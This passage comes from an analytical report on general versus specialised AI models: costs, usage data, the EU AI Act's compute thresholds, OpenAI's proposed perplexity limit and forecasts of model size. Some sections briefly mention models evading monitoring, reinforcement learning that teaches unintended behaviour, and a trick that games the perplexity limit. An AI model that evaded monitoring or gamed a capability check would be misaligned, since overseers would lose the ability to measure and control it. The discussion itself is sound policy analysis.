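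Alazraki's team reduced costs on longer tasks by holding an auction among agents. Each agent writes a short plan, and the system scores the plans for likely success and cost. Agents cheaper than the provisional winner can then improve their plans using examples from past auctions, and the best-scoring plan goes ahead. This cut costs by 35% and slightly raised the success rate compared with always using the largest agent. Established routers, which saw only the task description, did worse than the largest agent or failed to save money, and often did both.

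*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, which O'Reilly published in December 2026, describes a banking experiment. Nambiar adapted the instructions to the mistakes each model tended to make, and one version also sent difficult situations to a larger model. Nambiar then measured task success and the full cost of inference at three budget settings, using tasks held back for testing.

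The 7% figure excludes developers' time. If adapting the instructions took 80 hours at $80 an hour, the company would have to replace about $6,900 of frontier-model spending to recover the cost. The method also needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones. That is fairly simple when an agent has to make a particular transfer, but much harder when it gives financial advice.

### The cost of changing models

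Savings on inference also have to cover the cost of replacing the model in a system that people already use. Marshall reports on an October 2026 VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, in which 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system during the previous year while keeping the surrounding application. Of those, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, including 36% who said it took more than a month. Only 13% said it took almost no effort.

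In 55% of the model replacements surveyed, the new model performed at least as well as the old one. In the other 45%, performance fell, and the company either had to rework the application or went back to the original model. Engineers tailor prompts, tools and tests to the model they start with, and another model may respond to them differently. The survey covered replacements of every kind, so it doesn't show whether moving from a general model to a specialist is harder than moving between two general ones.

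The cost of switching models can keep a company on the one it already uses. Suppose switching takes one engineer six weeks, or $19,200 at $80 an hour, and saves $2,000 a month. The company needs almost ten months to recover the cost, and by then new models may have changed how much the switch saves. A company that built its application around a general model may therefore keep it even if a specialist would be cheaper to run, and a company with a reliable specialist may keep it after a general model has become cheaper or better.

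A small specialised model may need repeated fine-tuning, which adds to its cost. PayPal fine-tuned a small model for its shopping agent during internal testing, but later decided to do less fine-tuning. Ren Zhang, PayPal's head of AI product, explained that every new model means more work for a specialist team.

Companies building a new application have no old model to replace, so changes in price and quality should affect their choices before those of other companies. They can also divide the work between small and large models from the start. Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, uses small, tuned models for repetitive tasks such as matching people to projects, and larger models for open-ended work.

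## How are foundation models used now?

People use general assistants on a very large scale, and companies also run customised models for single jobs. The available data show no sign that either is displacing the other, but they cover general assistants much better than specialised models. OpenAI publishes detailed figures on ChatGPT, but nobody counts how much of the world's AI use goes to specialised models. The leading providers also don't disclose the size of the model behind each answer.

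### General assistants and personal agents

By July 2025, about 700 million people used ChatGPT every week. They sent over 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 25 per person per week, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of the research. People asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, asked the model to perform a task in 40%, and expressed themselves in 11%. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. People are clearly using ChatGPT as a general-purpose system, since the same product serves as a tutor, a reference book and a writing assistant.

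OpenAI's *Signals individual data* extends this record to September 2026 with a sample of messages from individually managed accounts. It leaves out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical work. This omission may matter more now, because Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that coding agent use by OpenAI's own researchers, valued at the prices developers pay, has recently doubled roughly every month.

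Counting messages also gives heavy users more weight. Someone who sends 200 messages a week counts 200 times as much as someone who sends one. When OpenAI studies which languages people use, it counts active users instead, so each person counts once.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, found in September 2025 that businesses handed Claude a task to complete in about 77% of the business use it sampled, while people using the Claude app did so in about half of conversations. Much of this business use probably comes from software that repeatedly sends Claude the same kind of request, which would make it task-specific use of a general model.

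Personal agents extend general-purpose use from answering questions to taking actions. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Fortune reported that OpenAI launched them in September 2026 and opened them in December to subscribers paying $20 a month. Meta offers a rival called Muse. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA. That figure doesn't show how many people kept using the agent or what they asked it to do.

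### What OpenRouter's records show

OpenRouter's records are more useful for studying model choice because they show which model handled each request. OpenRouter ranks models by the number of tokens they process in prompts and answers, not by users or spending. The rankings exclude requests that customers keep private, as well as any use of models bought directly from a developer such as OpenAI or run on the user's own hardware.

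On OpenRouter, two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed about 166 trillion tokens over thirty days in October 2026, 38% of the total for the ten most-used models. Claude Opus 5.5, in tenth place, processed 23 trillion. V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network but uses at most 16 billion of them for each token, so whether OpenRouter's customers prefer large or small models depends on whether we count all of a model's parameters or only those it uses for each token.

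*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic and sorted the open-weight models by total parameters into small (under 15 billion), medium (15 to 70 billion) and large. In the year to November 2025, small models lost share to medium and large ones. This classification would count V4.1 Flash as large, even though it needs about as much computation per token as a small model. It also leaves out closed models, which handled about two-thirds of all tokens and whose sizes are mostly secret.

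*The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, from Mozilla.ai, objects that many small models run on ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards, where OpenRouter can't count them. The objection is strong because the users with the most reason to choose a small model, such as those who need privacy or offline access, are the least likely to send requests through an online service. The decline that Aubakirova's team found is good evidence about developers who rent models online, but weak evidence about small models in general.

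The same study found that programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by November. To produce this estimate, software labelled a random sample of about 0.25% of requests, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. The growth in programming does not necessarily mean a shift towards specialised models, since Anthropic's general-purpose Claude models led in programming throughout the period. Aubakirova and colleagues put Claude's share at over 60% for most of that time, although their text describes this as a share of spending and their chart as a share of requests.

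### Why the measures disagree

A model's share of spending can be very different from its share of requests. Suppose a provider offers two models. Each day, the small one handles 900,000 requests averaging 2,000 tokens, at $0.30 per million tokens, and the large one handles 100,000 requests averaging 10,000 tokens, at $10 per million. Of the provider's 60,000 users, 50,000 use the small model and 30,000 use the large one, so 20,000 use both.

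| Measure | Small model | Large model | Small model's share | Large model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 50,000 | 30,000 | 83% | 50% |
| Requests | 900,000 | 100,000 | 90% | 10% |
| Tokens | 1.8 billion | 1 billion | 64% | 36% |
| Revenue | $540 | $10,000 | 5% | 95% |

The small model leads on users, requests and tokens, but the large model brings in 95% of the revenue. A reader could conclude from the request data that small models dominate, or from the accounts that hardly anyone pays for them. Neither source shows whether use is general or narrow, since the 900,000 short requests might come from people chatting about anything or from one company sorting its email.

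A model's rank on OpenRouter also depends on how use is measured. The free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra processed slightly more tokens than Claude Opus 5.5 in October, but its users paid nothing for them. In one week, a model called Jev 1.13 handled 603 million requests in OpenRouter's 10,000-token length category, more than any other named model, but it wasn't among the ten models that processed the most tokens.

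Revenue estimates are also uncertain. In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, Asplund estimates that OpenRouter's token volume nearly tripled after March 2026 while its revenue per token fell by about 60%. Together, those changes would raise revenue by at most 20%. But Asplund also estimates that revenue grew 29% a month for four months, which would nearly triple it. These estimates conflict, though they may cover different periods.

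### Companies that customise open-weight models

The best recent evidence on customised models comes from a congressional investigation of three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. The chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China reported the findings in November 2026. The committees obtained documents and briefings from all three companies. They chose the companies as illustrations, so the findings show how some companies use these models but not how common such use is.

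Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The summariser is specialised for a single task. The assistant has a broader job, and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, told The Information that the company also used OpenAI's newest models for this customer-service agent.

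These workloads are substantial for one company but much smaller than ChatGPT's. The number of messages people sent to ChatGPT each day in 2025 was about 7,600 times Airbnb's 330,000 daily exchanges and summaries. The comparison is rough because a support call transcript can be much longer than a chat message.

DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models in a "non-trivial" way, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). DoorDash defined this as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs, so all 25 together might have cost as little as $125,000. The number of families is therefore a poor guide to how much DoorDash uses them. DoorDash said it could replace most of the models almost immediately, but that replacing one built into a larger system could take up to six months.

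Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer for these models, so their use would not show up in the developers' revenue. Chinese models look very popular by other measures. The committees put them at 41% of downloads from the leading site for open models over the previous year, though a company may download a model once and use it millions of times, or never use it. They also accounted for about 60% of the tokens that US companies used on OpenRouter in July 2026, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026).

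Adopting an open-weight model doesn't necessarily mean specialising it. Fortune (2026) mentions reports that the start-up Lindy dropped Anthropic's models in favour of V4, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If Lindy uses V4 as DeepSeek released it, it has replaced one general-purpose model with another. The growing use of Chinese models is therefore much better evidence of demand for cheap models than of demand for specialised ones.

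### Cursor's move towards a broader model

Cursor's Composer models are specialised in a way that Lindy's probably aren't. Anysphere built Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, a general model from Moonshot AI, to work as a coding agent. Federico Cassano, a researcher at Cursor, told Sequoia Capital that a model that uses all its capacity for programming can be smaller, so the company can charge far less for it than a general model such as Claude Opus costs.

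A later version, Composer 2.5, cost $0.44 per task on average in a comparison cited by *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, while Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting cost $4.14. On Cursor's own benchmark, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% and Opus 64.8%. Cursor designed that benchmark to resemble its customers' work, so it may favour Cursor's model. Composer 2 is small only compared with the largest models, since the Kimi K2 line it comes from has about a trillion total parameters.

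Cursor now appears to be moving away from this approach. Co-founder Michael Truell said at a company event that Cursor was training a model from scratch with ten to twenty times as much compute as it used for its previous models, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*. The model would be about as large as the Opus and GPT models, and Cursor intended it for tasks beyond coding.

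In its own announcement, Cursor describes Composer as a coding model and says that a partnership with SpaceX will let the company train with far more compute, but it doesn't mention any use outside coding. The claim of a broader purpose therefore comes from The Decoder's report of the event.

If the report is right, Cursor decided that a general model was worth the extra cost even though it already had a successful specialised one. However, it had other reasons to change course. Cursor told the House committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). SpaceX also completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, which gave Cursor access to computing power that most application companies could never afford, so few of them could follow its example.

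### Biologists use both kinds of model

Biology is a good field for comparing general-purpose models with specialised ones, because specialised AI tools were well established there before chatbots. In *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, Abrishami found that 17% of biology preprints (papers posted online before peer review) on the bioRxiv server acknowledge using a language model. The share that acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold is only slightly higher.

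The method counts only the tools that authors disclose, and they probably disclose task-specific tools more reliably than general-purpose ones. A biologist who predicts a protein's structure with AlphaFold normally has to say so, because the prediction is part of the evidence, but may not think to mention using a chatbot to tidy up the introduction.

A study of writing style suggests that undisclosed use is very common. Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, looked for unusual increases in words that language models favour. By the end of 2025, 89% of the open-access biomedical papers in the study showed such an increase. Authors were about twice as likely to have used a model for a paragraph in the discussion section (68%) as in the methods section (32%). Kobak's papers are not the same as Epoch AI's preprints, but that difference alone probably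 doesn't explain the gap between 17% and 89%.

Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Mathematicians were using AI more by then, but some may also have become more willing to admit it.

Biologists mostly seem to use general-purpose and task-specific models for different parts of their work. Benchling's *2026 Biotech AI Report* (2026) surveyed biotech organisations and put AI adoption at 76% for literature review, a natural job for a language model, and 71% for predicting protein structures. The two figures add up to 147%, so if they cover the same group, at least 47% of respondents must have adopted both. Benchling sells software to such organisations, so its respondents may be keener on AI than most.

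### Is one kind of use displacing the other?

In the individual cases, companies don't appear to use general models less as they adopt specialised ones. Airbnb has used Qwen and OpenAI models in the same customer-service agent, many biotech organisations have adopted both kinds of tool, and Cursor is reportedly moving from a specialised model to a general one. However, none of these sources follows the same companies' workloads over time, so they can't rule out that specialised models are displacing general ones.

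There is strong evidence that general use is growing. OpenAI has tracked it for years, and new products such as Muse are attracting millions of people. Specialised use is probably growing too, since companies now have many more good open-weight models to customise. But most of the evidence for specialised use covers particular companies at a single point in time, so we can't say which kind of use is growing faster.

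Even perfect records of messages would not show how large the models answering them are. Suppose OpenAI began sending 60% of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages to a 50-billion-parameter model instead of a trillion-parameter one. The model answering the median message would then be one-twentieth the size, but the number of users, the number of messages and the topics people discuss could all stay the same.

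The same problem arises when counting general and specialised models. A personal agent that looks like one general system could send its web searches to one small specialised model and its purchases to another. A product can also look more independent than it is. The public learned that Composer 2 was built on a Chinese general model only because an outside developer identified it.

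## Could laws and safety limits decide the outcome?

The main laws so far neither stop models from growing nor favour narrow tools over general ones, though rules could do either. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 impose duties on developers of powerful models but don't limit the models' size. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a ceiling based on how well a pretrained model predicts text. If companies adopted it, the largest models might stop growing for a while, though their abilities would probably keep improving through reinforcement learning.

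### How the EU AI Act treats size and generality

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and how strict those duties are depends partly on training compute. Developers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of this. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause serious harm across the EU. Its developer must also test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

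The Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. A model of that scale that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify. The classification depends on what the model can do, so a model remains general-purpose even if a phone company limits the assistant built on it to billing questions.

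Most specialisation does not trigger a developer's duties under the guidelines. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model normally takes on those duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, a third of the pretraining compute is about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning all of its active parameters on a billion tokens would take about 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 11,000 times less.

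The Act also regulates particular uses, whatever the size of the model. It classes credit scoring as high-risk but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud. Revolut fine-tunes the same family of small models for both jobs, so it could face strict duties for one and much lighter ones for the other. A company can therefore face stricter duties for a narrow tool than for a general chat assistant.

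### Why a compute threshold doesn't fix model size

Because training compute depends on the amount of data as well as on active parameters, developers can reach 10²⁵ operations with models of very different sizes:

| Active parameters | Training tokens | Total parameters at 8x sparsity | Total parameters at 30x sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 83 trillion | 160 billion | 600 billion |
| 50 billion | 33 trillion | 400 billion | 1.5 trillion |
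| 200 billion | 8.3 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 6 trillion |

Pretraining V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion total parameters, took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Post-training probably pushed the total above it. The largest Llama 3 model has a quarter as many parameters, but it uses all of them for every token, and training it on about 15 trillion tokens took nearly four times as much compute. A developer who wanted to stay under the threshold could make a model sparser, which might increase its total size.

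More models will cross any fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would be trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. For 2030 it projected 235 models, with 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. These figures count each new training run once, so they leave out the many fine-tuned versions. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to cope with many models or keep raising the threshold. If they keep raising it to follow the largest models, the law will not restrain growth.

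A threshold of 10²⁶ would also miss some of the most capable models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less, including some that advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Nesov, replying to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that Mythos and Fable could still have used more than 10²⁶. Since June, Anthropic has urged regulators to use 10²⁵ for large developers, which it expects would bring more of its own models under the rules.

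How regulators count compute also matters. Epoch AI warns that thresholds often leave out distillation and synthetic data generation, although the EU Act's introductory text mentions synthetic data. Thresholds can also miss the compute a model uses for reasoning after release. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that such reasoning challenges laws based on the assumption that pretraining scale drives progress.

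### OpenAI's proposed limit

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on AI capability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

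OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the tokens that actually appear probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. These multiply to 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. The natural logarithm of perplexity is the loss in the scaling laws, so a limit on either is also a limit on the other.

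*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for this measure and publishes OpenAI's own scores. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and recent models below 0.8. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Models would reach a limit 0.04 below the current best score in about three months at the new rate, compared with almost two years at the old one. The trend is uncertain because OpenAI measured it on a small held-out set of its own code.

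A perplexity limit wouldn't directly cap the number of parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues' constants gave the same predicted loss for a 35-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion one, and would give it for a 140-billion one trained on about 0.79 trillion tokens. If that loss were the limit, all three models would be legal, even though the largest would need about 13% more compute to train than the 70-billion one and twice as much per token to run.

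A company at the limit would therefore have little reason to make its models bigger and a strong reason to make them cheaper to run. As training methods improved, the size needed to reach the permitted loss would fall, so the largest models might shrink. However, a larger model with the same loss might store more facts or improve more with reinforcement learning, and a company might accept the extra cost.

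### Ways round a perplexity limit

The most serious objection is that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's data but argued that a limit needs other measures too. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and led the 2020 scaling-law study. The scores below come from 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, and from Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*:

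| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Much of o3's ability came from reinforcement learning rather than a larger pretraining run like GPT-4.5's. Such a limit would therefore restrain growth in size more than growth in ability.

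Kaplan expects companies to respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach models unintended behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining, and proposed using it alongside other measurements. Kaplan wants those measurements to include a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

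Companies could also worsen their scores without weakening their models. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so one such token in the test makes its perplexity infinite. The model would pass any limit and still be very useful. An auditor would easily notice this trick, but might miss a subtler one.

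Even honest scores can be hard to compare because they depend on the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, so each has a total loss of 90. If one model's tokenizer divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other's into 120, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. Measuring loss per character would solve this problem but wouldn't prevent deliberate manipulation.

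Larsen and colleagues support a limit anyway, because it would slow progress and companies could improve the rules over time. They warn that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force. If a company then broke the limit or regulators relaxed it, the company could use all those methods at once and catch up quickly. A few years of stable model sizes under such a limit would therefore be little help in predicting model sizes after it ended.

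### When the most capable model isn't available to everyone

A developer can also build a very large model and limit who uses it. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. These organisations, about fifty according to Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling*, were given access so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but found that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

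During the brief restriction, the most capable Claude model was not the one most people used. Then in June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model. Someone planning a holiday may never trigger them, while a security researcher might often get answers from the weaker model. If the safeguards affect only a small share of requests, they will barely change the size of the model that answers a typical request.

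A company can still use a restricted model to train smaller models or speed up its own research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed limiting this as well, according to 凤凰网科技. Under his proposal, for a period after training a new model, companies would not develop stronger AI with internal models that could advance the frontier. This could slow the growth of later models even if customers noticed no change.

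### The case for choosing narrow tools

Some advocates of narrow AI want governments to discourage general systems even where those systems are more useful. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the greatest danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in one system. He argues that a system lacking at least one of these is easier to control, and that powerful tools could still provide most of the benefits people want from AI. He proposes stricter legal liability for systems that combine all three, and a cap of 10²⁷ operations on training compute. Our World in Data's figure for GPT-6 Astra's training compute is only slightly below that cap, so the cap could soon affect the largest models.

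Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives a different argument for task-focused systems. It holds that people want particular services, such as translation or engineering design, and that developers can provide them without building a single agent that pursues its own long-term goals. Each service can have a limited task, limited resources and a clear end point, which makes its results easier to check.

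One objection is that general systems are more useful, since they are easier to adapt to new jobs and have overtaken several well-known specialist systems. If only some countries or companies accepted limits on general systems, customers could switch to one from elsewhere. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen similarly argues that competition favours systems that can act for themselves, because they get better results than tools that only advise.

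Developers could also combine narrow tools into a general system. Separate programs for searching the web, writing code and sending email are each limited, but a planner that can use all three could do a wide range of work. Legal tests of each tool separately would miss this, but a test of the whole product could detect it, since a planner that understands varied requests is itself fairly general. Drexler accepts that a collection of services could have general abilities, but argues that it could still be safer than a single agent. The possibility of combining tools is therefore a stronger objection to a legal ban on general models than to Drexler's way of designing systems.

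Narrow models aren't necessarily safe either. A specialised biology model might help someone design a dangerous virus even if it couldn't hold a conversation. Governments would therefore need rules for dangerous specialised models as well as for general systems.

### Barring Chinese open-weight models from federal work

The House committee chairs who investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor want to bar Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives. They warn that removing the models later would take years, as The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). DoorDash's estimates were six months or less.

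A ban on Chinese models would affect specialised models because many companies build theirs by fine-tuning Chinese ones. A contractor could keep its labelled examples and tests but would have to repeat the fine-tuning on another model. If it already updated its specialised models regularly, it could switch at the next update and avoid much of the extra expense.

Small specialised models would probably be the easiest to replace. Airbnb's pricing classifier, for example, already uses one of Google's small Gemma models. Contractors that need a very large open-weight model would have fewer options, since the largest ones now come from Chinese companies. Some would probably switch to closed American models, which are usually general-purpose. The ban could move some demanding work from customised models to general ones.

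The ban's reach would depend on how Congress defined federal contract work. If it covered only systems used for the government, a contractor could keep its Chinese models for other customers, but would have to maintain two versions. If it covered a contractor's whole business, contractors would have to replace far more of their specialised models. Officials would also have to decide whether a heavily retrained model still counted as Chinese. They would need a way to identify the base model, since companies don't always disclose it, as Cursor's Composer 2 showed.

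## How uncertain are the forecasts?

Most forecasts of model size and use are too vague to score, or depend on figures that developers keep secret. Forecasts for the next few years are also very sensitive to their assumptions. Nesov predicts a 2028 model with 240 trillion parameters, but plausible changes to his inputs put it anywhere between about 30 trillion and 400 trillion.

### Five forecasts of model size

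The oldest of these forecasts comes from Sam Altman, who told an audience at MIT in April 2023 that AI was at "the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models". Meyer (2023) reported the remark in Fortune a month after GPT-4 came out.

| Forecast | Made | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: the era of giant models is ending | April 2023 | Too vague to score |
| Erdil: 80% chance that most next-generation models have more parameters than GPT-4 | December 2024 | Unscorable, because the sizes are secret |
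| Erdil: 60% chance that sizes then grow less than tenfold in three years | December 2024 | Open until 2028 |
| Josh You: no new pretraining run of 10²⁷ operations until 2027 | 2025 | Probably right, but only just |
| Nesov: a 240-trillion-parameter model in 2028 | 2026 | Open |

Altman's remark fits the following two years well, since GPT-4o was probably much smaller than GPT-4, but it fits 2026 badly because OpenAI seems to have returned to larger models. According to VentureBeat, he allowed for this by saying that "maybe parameter count will trend up", and he compared the focus on size to the old race for faster chip clock speeds. He gave no date or number, so almost any outcome is compatible with what he said.

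Some observers thought a chip shortage had prompted the remark. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, thought developers might have made their models larger than necessary. Either explanation would account for a temporary drop in size, but not for models staying small once chips become plentiful.

Erdil gave probabilities, which is much more useful, but "next-generation models" is a loose category. Erdil had GPT-5 and Claude 4 in mind. Li estimates from a test of factual recall that GPT-5 has about 2 trillion parameters, slightly above the usual estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. The same method gives only 620 billion for GPT-4, which would make GPT-5 more than three times as large. Nesov suspects that early versions of GPT-5 used the same pretrained model as GPT-4o, in which case GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.

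Open-weight models went against Erdil's first forecast. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 had 671 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and leading open-weight models didn't pass 1.8 trillion until the summer of 2026. However, Erdil was mainly forecasting other models.

The outcome of Erdil's second forecast may depend on which model we start from. If we start from 2 trillion parameters for GPT-5, the tenfold limit is 20 trillion. Astra's rumoured 10 trillion is within that limit, but the 30-trillion-parameter model Nesov projects for 2027 is not. If we start instead from GPT-4.5, which Nesov thinks may have had about 7 trillion parameters, the limit is about 70 trillion, and the projected 2027 model would be well within it.

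Josh You based his forecast on the number of chips available. He told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and would need at least 200,000, probably more, for a run of 10²⁷ operations. We can check this roughly. An Nvidia H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, so 200,000 of them working at 40% of their peak for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) would do:

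200,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations

Josh You thought it would be "pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to tie up around half its chips for three months, because it also needed them for customers and experiments.

His forecast has held so far if Our World in Data's estimate of 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations for Astra is right. That estimate is only 6% below the threshold, and its likely error is much larger than that. Nesov assumes that the largest 2026 models took 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations to pretrain, which would make the forecast wrong. A company could also have finished a larger run without releasing the model. In August the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 repeated a rumour that OpenAI was preparing a larger pretraining run than Astra's, code-named Doug.

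### Applying Nesov's method to earlier years

Nobody can score Nesov's 2028 projection yet, but we can compare his method's results for 2023 to 2026 with outside estimates of leading models.

| Year | Nesov's method | Outside estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.3 trillion | GPT-4: 1.8 trillion |
| 2024 | 1.1 to 1.3 trillion | GPT-4o: 0.2 trillion; Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 0.4 trillion |
| 2025 | 7.2 trillion | GPT-5: 2 trillion |
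| 2026 | 10 trillion | Claude Fable 5: 3.5 trillion; GPT-6 Astra: 10 trillion (rumoured) |

The method is fairly accurate for 2023, although Nesov based that year's training compute on rumours about GPT-4. For 2024 and 2025, its estimates are roughly three to six times too large. One reason is that Nesov estimates the largest model a company could sensibly train and serve, which may not be the one it sells most widely. If GPT-4.5 really had about 7 trillion parameters, the method was right about the largest model of 2025, but OpenAI then built GPT-5 on a smaller one.

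Nesov argues that companies will have little reason to keep their largest models far below the size the hardware allows. But companies probably did so in 2024 because demand for cheap inference was so high, and they could do so again in 2028.

His projection also requires unusually fast growth, from 10 trillion parameters to 240 trillion in two years, or 4.9-fold a year. Moonshot's increase from Kimi K2 to K3, one of the fastest recently, was 2.8-fold in a year. At the other extreme, BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up and reshape* (2026) gives Omdia's figure of 5% growth a year. At that rate, a 10-trillion-parameter model would be followed by one of only 11 trillion in 2028.

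### How far one assumption moves the 2028 model

Nesov's 2028 case assumes 2 × 10²⁸ operations of training compute, 30x sparsity and 200 trillion tokens of unique data. When unique data is scarce, his rules reduce to one formula:

total parameters = s × (C/6)^0.75 ÷ (r^0.25 × U^0.5)

Here s is sparsity, C is training compute, U is the number of unique tokens, and r is the ideal number of training tokens per active parameter. Nesov takes r to be 240 at 30x sparsity and 120 at 8x.

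Suppose developers turn out to have 400 trillion unique tokens. Doubling U divides the predicted size by the square root of two:

240 trillion ÷ 1.41 ≈ 170 trillion

The extra data would make the 2028 model about 30% smaller and probably better, since the developer would not have to repeat as much data. A model smaller than Nesov predicts would therefore not necessarily mean that progress had slowed.

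The same rules give these results for other changes:

| Change to the 2028 case | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion |
| Twice the unique data | 5.6 trillion | 170 trillion |
| Half the unique data | 11 trillion | 330 trillion |
| Twice the training compute | 13 trillion | 400 trillion |
| Half the training compute | 4.7 trillion | 140 trillion |
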